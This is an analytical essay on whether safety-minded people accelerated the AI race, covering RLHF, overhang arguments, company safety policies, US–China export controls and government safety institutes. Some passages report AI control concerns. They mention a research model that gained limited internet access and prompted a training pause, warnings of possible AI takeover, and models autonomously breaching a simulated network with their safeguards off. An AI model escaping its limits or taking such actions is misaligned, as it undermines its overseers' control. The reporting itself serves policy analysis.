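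Ngo relies partly on memory and on two recent books, and he often infers motives from results. He claimed that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, but withdrew the claim after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. His general claim that safety research and product research overlap has some independent support. The paper *Safetywashing* reported that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested closely tracked models' general ability.

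Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, accepted much of the history but questioned the conclusions drawn from it. He thought almost any progress on alignment would make AI easier to sell, because many of the worst faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also argued that Ngo would have to show that the harm outweighed the safety benefits. Ngo answered that nobody can do this calculation reliably, so people with salaries and influence at stake should not rely on it. Ngo's answer is a good reason to distrust the researchers' optimism, but it also makes his own view of the damage hard to prove.

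### Did human feedback matter much?

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He did not expect simple human feedback to control very powerful systems, because people could not judge some of those systems' actions. But he thought researchers had to build the simple method before they could study its failures, and that more ambitious methods would use the same parts.

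Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over three and a half years, which may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI at the time, but not the top ten.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this far too low. He believed that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that the launch had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He added that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own system for human-feedback training in the year and a half after GPT-3. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

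Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's chat format, its ease of use and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become. He thought training the model on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Ngo replied with an OpenAI result in which people preferred a small model's answers, after training from human feedback, to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, pointed out that the small model had been trained to please the same people who judged it. Ngo agreed that allowing for this could reduce the figure considerably.

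Christiano and Habryka also disagree about how to divide responsibility. Christiano argued that Habryka's method would assign 100% of the responsibility several times over, since the same argument applies to Google's research, Microsoft's money or OpenAI's existence. In a comment on the same post, he predicted that Schulman's team would have built something equally good without his own work.

Ngo's best answer is that the people who would supposedly have done the work anyway were often other safety researchers. By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all trained chatbots from human feedback, and people who cared about alignment had worked on all three. If each group kept going because the others would, then "someone else will do it" was a poor excuse for the community as a whole, even if it was true for each researcher. Schulman's case complicates both arguments, because he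 was mainly a reinforcement-learning researcher who might well have built a chatbot for ordinary scientific reasons, but he had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### The overhang argument

Some safety researchers went further and argued that moving faster now could make AI safer later by reducing any overhang. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips or money, that developers could suddenly put into AI. Suppose companies hold back, and the largest training run costs only $1 billion when everyone realises what AI can do. The companies could then raise spending tenfold within a year or two, and AI might become dangerous before anyone had studied the systems in between. If the largest run already cost $10 billion, another tenfold increase would be much harder.

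Christiano made this argument in defence of human-feedback research. He would rather the first systems able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, so he wanted progress to be slow at that stage. Under this argument, each level of ability arrives sooner, but there is more time between the last fairly safe system and the first very dangerous one.

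Ngo objects that people used the overhang argument to justify speeding up whatever they were working on. One person could defend work on better algorithms because chips would remain scarce, and another could defend more investment because good ideas would remain scarce. If both succeeded, nothing would be left to slow progress. Ngo heard Altman use the argument in 2022 or 2023 and later learned that Altman hoped to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Those factories would increase the supply of hardware, which the argument had treated as a limit.

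In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In response, Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, predicted that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027.

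If METR is right, progress is accelerating at the stage when Christiano hoped it would be slow. There is little sign of the extra time for safety work that proponents of the overhang argument expected. This does not refute the argument, because progress might have been even faster if a large stock of unused chips had been waiting. But even Marks, who defended much of the alignment research, said that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect. Christiano now expects very rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

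### ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is the most important event that can count towards the score. The Atlantic reported a year later that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had been spreading inside OpenAI in autumn 2022. According to three people who had worked at OpenAI, its leaders told staff that November to launch a chatbot within weeks. The staff put a chat interface on an existing model, and the company called the result a "low-key research preview".

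As rumoured, Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. In a March 2023 statement of its views, the company wrote, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It released Claude that month, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. Ngo, who is usually critical of Anthropic, praises the earlier decision to wait.

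Anthropic gave up the chance to have the first famous chatbot by holding Claude back, which is good evidence that its founders meant what they said about races. But if The Atlantic's sources were right, OpenAI's leaders hurried because they thought Anthropic might release a chatbot. Anthropic could contribute to the race just by being a capable competitor, even without releasing anything. This also fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, since one team had learned something about another's progress.

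Google showed a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it as a public chatbot. ChatGPT's success led Google's managers to declare a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google had the researchers, computers and money to move sooner, so its caution suggests that the race was not inevitable in 2022, though it may have been by 2024 or 2025.

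Companies still took some precautions while competing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023, a long wait for a company in a race. The evidence from this period shows that competition led companies to release chatbots sooner, but it is much less clear that they skipped safety tests to do so.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

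The companies' own safety policies are better evidence about precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what safeguards each one requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

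Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in a similar direction, in two main steps:

- **September 2023:** The first version committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.
- **October 2024:** Anthropic added a note about rivals that passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case it might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".
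- **February 2026:** The third version dropped the commitment to stop alone. Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine in 2026 that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals, including that its researchers had found it hard to prove that a model was below a danger threshold.

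The reasoning in the 2024 note is sound for one company but dangerous if the whole industry adopts it. If one developer has already released a system that can help people build biological weapons, a second such system may add little risk. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. The 2026 condition has a similar weakness, because in a close race perhaps no company can be sure it is ahead.

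In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that a race could encourage companies to cut corners on safety and governance. Critics usually have to infer that motive, but two companies wrote it into their policies or stated it openly. The clauses show that competition made the companies' promises more conditional, but not that either company has released a model with weaker safeguards because of a rival.

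Some evidence also supports what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he says that Anthropic has tried to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others will compete on safety too. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its own policy in May 2024. Anthropic probably helped make such policies normal, but the companies could also follow one another in weakening them.

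### Slowing down in 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down voluntarily, which neither would have done if competition controlled everything the companies did. In June, Anthropic called for "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. According to Fudan University's summary of the proposal, Anthropic thought that a company pausing alone would fall behind and achieve much less. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he doubted the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead".

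In July company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which by its latest count 1,386 people have signed, including Sutskever and Schulman. The signatories say that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, so they largely accept the critics' description of the race. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better by cooperating but each does worse by cooperating alone, so companies in that position may sincerely ask for a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down by themselves.

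OpenAI stopped some of its work three times in 2026. Altman said that the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company lost time in a close race because of these pauses. However, at least two of them followed failures of control, and a company might stop after such a failure for the same reason that a factory stops after an accident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

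Anthropic's delay is better evidence against the warning, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

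The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Its response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026), called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two estimates of the delay's effect are compatible, because six weeks could shrink Anthropic's lead considerably but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, since Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work would continue.

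Another of Anthropic's measures may matter more. The company has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such a rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. These figures depend on many uncertain assumptions, but they suggest that repeatedly restricting the use of AI to build AI can delay superintelligence more than a single late start.

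### What would have happened without them

Nobody knows how fast AI would have developed without the safety community. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own work. One of Ngo's commenters, who thought the community's effect was often exaggerated, still estimated an upper limit of two to four years. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, has said that its founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, which is plausible given how much investors have since put into AI. But if OpenAI had not trained GPT-3, investors might have taken much longer to see that larger language models were worth funding.

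The public record also leaves out much of the community's restraint. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, wrote in reply to Ngo that in early 2023 his group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable and had decided not to write about them. Gao had urged another research group not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, a way of getting better answers by having a model reason in steps. Other people usually found the same ideas soon afterwards, so these decisions may have delayed progress only a little, but a fair account of what safety-minded people did should still include them.

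Events after December 2021 support the weak version. A company founded by safety researchers appears to have prompted OpenAI to launch ChatGPT quickly, and ChatGPT then drew Google into releasing a chatbot it had been reluctant to offer. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later made some of their safety promises depend on what competitors did. The rival explanation predicts that companies would react to competitors, but gives no reason to expect safety-minded founders to be so prominent among them.

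The strong version of the claim, that the race would have started years later without safety-minded people, remains unproven. Google, Meta and Chinese companies had good commercial reasons to build large models, and the technology they needed was getting cheaper every year. The evidence does show who set off several important moves in the race. The slowdowns of 2026 count somewhat against the strong version, though they have been short so far. Events have therefore partly borne out the warning about races.

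## Who spread the idea of a race with China?

American AI companies compete mostly with one another, but their leaders often point to China to explain why they cannot slow down. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could itself do harm. By 2025 the technology analyst Paul Triolo thought it had. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he called the idea of an arms race between the United States and China a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and traced it partly to Anthropic and to effective altruist donors.

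The weak version of the warning is that people linked to AI safety visibly helped to spread the idea of a race with China, and that this idea changed government policy. The strong version is that they were its main promoters, and that their talk drew China into a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The rival explanation is that two hostile powers, defence contractors and companies that dislike regulation would have produced the same idea and the same policies without them.

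### How talk can start a race

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 as a false belief that leads people to make it true. For example, a sound bank can fail because its depositors hear that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

Two countries can talk themselves into a race in a similar way. Suppose each government values the possible outcomes like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

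- 4 if both countries hold back
- 3 if it races alone
- 2 if both race
- 0 if it holds back while the other races

If p is the probability that the other country will race, then:

value of holding back = 4(1 − p)

value of racing = 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

Racing becomes the better choice once p is above one third. A government that puts p at 20% will hold back. If its advisers persuade it that p is 40%, it will race, even though the other country has done nothing new. The other government then notices, raises its own estimate and races too. This makes the advisers seem to have been right.

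If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner could dominate the loser, racing is the better choice whatever p is, and more careful language would not change that. Much of the argument about China is about which set of numbers is closer to the truth. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a decisive military prize would make racing tempting but also self-defeating, because it would raise the risks of a war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

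### The Chinese plan and the defence contractors

The most detailed account of who spread the idea of a race is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a paper Liu wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Ó hÉigeartaigh was therefore helping to judge a warning he had co-written. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, and reports that under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded two institutions that influenced American policy on China. Criticism of one's own funder is usually fairly credible, but the article may be gentler on the funder than an outsider would have been.

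Liu dates American fears to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence contractor and consultancy, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. According to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Amodei, also at OpenAI then, warned in 2017 that a race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

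These events came too early to count towards the score, but they show that companies were promoting the idea of a race for commercial reasons before safety-linked people had much influence in Washington. Defence companies took it up next. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon might have bought the software without the warnings, but neither company needed a theory of AI catastrophe to see that talk of a Chinese threat could help its business.

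### An argument against regulation

Technology companies also used competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, when senators questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to national rivalry. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen said that policymakers who favoured regulating AI changed their minds when he brought up China.

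Here the safety community mostly lost out, because companies were often resisting rules it wanted, including some of the state bills. The story also came from outside the companies. He and Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", attributed the framing largely to officials and policy experts who saw AI as a matter of national security. Critics in the same literature added that the framing benefited technology firms and defence contractors.

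### The chip controls of October 2022

Safety-linked people had a larger part in the export controls that the Biden administration announced on 7 October 2022. These blocked sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the thinking behind the controls to the National Security Commission on AI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The commission, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended such controls in 2021. CSET researchers Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had written reports on cutting off China's supply.

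By 2021 all three had joined the administration, along with CSET's first head, Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy was a major donor to CSET. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. Triolo adds that the idea of governing AI by controlling chips first became popular among alignment researchers, who wanted to prevent misuse by anyone. In 2021 and 2022, however, the focus narrowed to China.

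These officials had powerful allies with other motives. Donald Trump's first administration had restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, in 2019 and extended American controls to chips made abroad in 2020. Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted "as large of a lead as possible". China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made the work more urgent. Given his aims, Biden might well have imposed controls without CSET, though perhaps later or less skilfully.

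The export controls also don't fit the simple story that Silicon Valley persuaded Washington that it was in a race with China in order to profit. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fought the controls, as did the three largest American makers of chip equipment. A former Commerce Department official recalled that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn". Fear of China helped companies that sold software to the Pentagon, but those that sold chips to China lost customers.

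### "Entente" and "Situational Awareness"

After ChatGPT's release, some Biden officials began to think about the controls in terms of AGI. According to Transformer, three ideas spread in Washington: that AGI would come soon, that it would come suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. People worried about superintelligence had been discussing versions of all three for years. Open Philanthropy also funded the RAND Corporation and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in federal agencies and congressional offices, so officials had several ways to meet people with such views.

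Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, gave these ideas their best-known form in June 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power supply to stay ahead. Lawfare reported that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. The fund has since grown to more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres, so he has a financial interest in persuading others of the essay's argument, though he may also sincerely believe it.

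Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed that autumn. It proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a RAND draft, in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. They would offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits for becoming more democratic. Those that refused would face a stronger, AI-enhanced military. Seven years earlier, Amodei had feared that a race with China would cause a safety catastrophe. He could reply that the race had come anyway and that democracies should win it. Similar reasoning had led safety-minded people to found AI companies.

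The AI safety community was divided over this strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark noted that it was gaining support among AI safety people as well as in national-security and technology circles, but argued that it went against America's security interests. In a later post, he described a growing split in the community, with one camp wanting to "race to superintelligence safely". *Against racing to AGI*, which its supporters also shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that racing was in nobody's interest and that winning might not bring complete dominance.

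In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The timing suggests that Aschenbrenner's essay may have influenced the commission, but does not prove it.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

Trump's second administration kept the idea of a race with China but dropped most of the theory about AGI. It opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that America is in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI", and proposed less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI. OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan, and cited China in support of every request, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that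 Google had also presented AI as a global competition that policy would decide.

But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can help America win. In 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in return for 15% of the revenue, and that December Trump approved sales of the stronger H200, a decision Sullivan called "nuts".

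Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended the change partly by arguing that AI progress had plateaued. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have since been improving about twice as fast as before, so that is a poor reason now. The reversal is still strong evidence for the rival explanation, because the race narrative became more prominent even as it lost many of its safety-linked advocates in government and their main argument. In 2026 Trump was still announcing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

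### Was China racing?

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and help the country cope with an ageing population. Liu found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that some companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but that China as a whole is running several other races, including one to make models more efficient.

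People who think the rivalry is real have good evidence too. China has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its army buys commercial AI models. At a congressional hearing covered in AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the country was desperate for American-designed chips because AI was already changing war, government and business. This demand shows that China wants powerful AI, but it could want the chips for factories and weapons without trying to reach superintelligence first.

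A shortage of chips could also explain much of China's restraint. An analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, projected that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. A government with so few chips would probably emphasise adoption whether or not it wanted AGI. Evidence from before the controls is a better guide to its intentions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Liu that the AI+ plan closely matched how the party had imagined AI six years earlier, as a tool for economic and social goals.

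Some people in China also worry about safety. In The Cairo Review, Triolo describes a closed meeting at the February 2025 Paris AI summit where China introduced its own network of AI safety organisations, whose work includes ways to test models. Anthropic agrees that concern is growing among researchers in China's AI companies and policy circles. These researchers could be partners for American officials who want to discuss limits, though China could worry about AI and still want to have it first.

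### Export controls as a safety measure

Anthropic's safety argument for the controls is that if Chinese companies catch up, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It says better enforcement could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It also says Chinese companies are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with China, and dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line.

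Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He pointed out that past general-purpose technologies took decades to change armies and economies, so a lead of a year or two may matter less than Anthropic thinks. He doubted that a large American lead would make AI safer, and thought that tighter controls would undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments one day need to use the chips to verify an agreement. He conceded that the controls might still be justified despite this. Ding also joked that AGI had been two years away since 2017, which is less persuasive after the progress of 2026.

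A lead over China would also do nothing to slow the race inside America. OpenAI and Anthropic would still push each other to move faster even if every Chinese company closed. The controls may keep out a less careful competitor, which is a safety benefit, but the lead provides extra time only if American companies or their government agree to use it that way.

### How far the prophecy came true

American officials came to believe in the race and acted on that belief, which is the first half of the feedback loop. China responded to the American chip controls by restricting exports of critical minerals, and Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the chip controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan had made it much harder to argue for safety guardrails in China. But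 China's drive to make its own chips began years before October 2022, so the controls can at most have strengthened it.

The strong version of the warning has so far been wrong about China. As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though American policy could provoke it to do so. The warning's claim about the safety community was always doubtful, because defence contractors and technology companies spread the idea of a race earlier and kept spreading it after Washington had lost interest in AGI.

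The evidence supports the weak version well. Researchers with safety-linked funding helped design the chip controls, and Amodei and Aschenbrenner gave Washington a reason to treat AGI as something only one country could win. Rivalry alone would probably have produced some controls, but it doesn't explain why officials came to justify them with ideas about superintelligence. The 2018 warning was partly right about the safety community in particular.

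## Did government safety institutes provide independent expertise?

A government can control the sale of chips without knowing what a particular AI model can do. Britain and the United States set up safety institutes partly to avoid relying on companies' claims about their own models. The STS scholars who criticised the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering gave reasons to expect two problems with such institutes.

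One warning is about narrowing, in which experts reduce public questions to the risks they know how to measure. In the weak version, the institutes concentrate on risks that suit technical tests and leave out wider questions. In the strong version, they do this because of the experts' own preferences, and governments treat the test results as if they answered the whole question. The rival explanation is that politicians set the agenda for their own reasons and the experts measured what they were asked to.

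The other warning is that the institutes depend on the companies they oversee. The weak version is that they can test only what companies let them test, which visibly limits their work. The strong version is that they also soften their findings to keep their access. The rival explanation is that companies want competent outsiders to find faults in their models, so the institutes can be frank and still get access.

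### How the institutes began

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology after the Bletchley summit, made the taskforce permanent and promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level every year until 2030, provided the institute still needed the money. In the United States, NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, launched an institute at President Biden's direction, with a much smaller budget.

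| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision, with no law of its own | President's direction, inside an existing agency |
| Early budget | £100 million for the taskforce | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
| Staff | Taskforce researchers, many from AI companies and universities | Officials and safety researchers |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 |
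| First remit | Misuse, harms to society, safeguards and loss of control | The science of AI safety |
| Remit after renaming | Security and crime, with loss of control still included | "Demonstrable risks", foreign AI and help for industry |
| Penalty for refusing access | None | None |

The institutes recruited from the same small circle as the companies' safety teams. Ian Hogarth, chair of the British institute, was a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had led work on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, became its chief scientist. The department also planned to borrow staff from AI companies. Paul Christiano went to the American institute, whose first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House and later joined Anthropic. Few people in either civil service knew how to test a frontier model, so the institutes probably had few other places to find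 experts. But testers who may later want a job at an AI company have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Other countries soon followed. The American institute hosted the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. Members compare methods and have run joint tests, some in several languages. This helps smaller countries that could not build a testing team alone, but the network cannot make a company hand over a model. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that fits the criticism that experts reduce safety to what they can measure.

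### Who narrowed the questions?

The British institute's first plan was broad. One of its four priorities was AI's effect on society, including psychological harm, privacy, biased outputs, discrimination and trust in democratic institutions. The department also suggested creating ways for the public to help assess risks, and a process for anyone to report harm from an AI system.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He gave it a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and announced closer work with the defence ministry's scientists. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee ten days later, Kyle (2025)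 wrote that his department was addressing bias in other ways, such as a funding competition for methods to reduce it. He said the change matched "public expectations", but cited no survey or consultation.

That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign influence through rival countries' AI. CIO Dive quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute had kept its core mission under the new name. CAISI stayed inside NIST,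 kept testing models, and became industry's main point of contact with the government.

Politicians made both changes, which favours the rival explanation. The choice of subjects also fits the Asilomar critique badly. Kyle dropped bias, which researchers have measured in machine learning for years with many standard tests, and kept the risk that people might lose control of an AI system, for which nobody has a comparably settled test. If the experts had simply kept what they could measure, the choice should have gone the other way. In his letter he warned that danger might come "from the models themselves", citing the International AI Safety Report, an expert review whose secretariat the institute was set up to house.

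Some of the narrowing had probably happened before Kyle's announcement. He said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security "from the start". If they were right, bias had never received much attention, despite its place in the 2023 plan. Both men had an obvious reason to play down the change, so their statements alone are not strong evidence. But the institute's first published model tests, in May 2024, support their account, since they covered hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. The experts seem to have followed their own interests before the minister made their choice official.

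The narrowing was only partial. The research areas the AI Security Institute lists still include two that are not easy to reduce to a score: human influence (the use of AI to sway people's views and reduce their autonomy) and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads.

Critics objected to the military connection as well as to the missing subjects. The AI Now Institute, a research group Whittaker had co-founded, argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that the partnership with defence scientists turned the government's attention towards military uses of frontier AI. It warned that these systems have security weaknesses and could themselves endanger national security. A body that tests models for the defence ministry need not promote them for military use, but it may find it awkward to criticise such promotion.

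### The case for narrow testing

A small institute may do more good by testing a few things well than by trying to cover everything AI affects. In 2023, a few private organisations, mostly AI companies, were testing the most advanced systems, and the department admitted that governments had no way to verify the results. Some tests also need classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, which only a government can supply. A university cannot easily check how much a model would help someone make a nerve agent, though it can study bias in a released chatbot.

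The British institute built this capacity quickly. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) states that the institute's testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body, and that the institute was helping companies fix weaknesses before their systems came into wide use. These claims are self-reported, but the detailed results the institute has published make them credible.

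The best recent example is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). It reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time, and no model had beaten even a much easier network until April. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models could do under favourable conditions, not what an ordinary customer could do with them.

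Officials could use this finding straight away. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the design of the harder networks, told organisations to reassess their resilience. In 2022 no government could have run such a test, let alone connected it to public advice on security. This is evidence that even a narrow institute can be useful.

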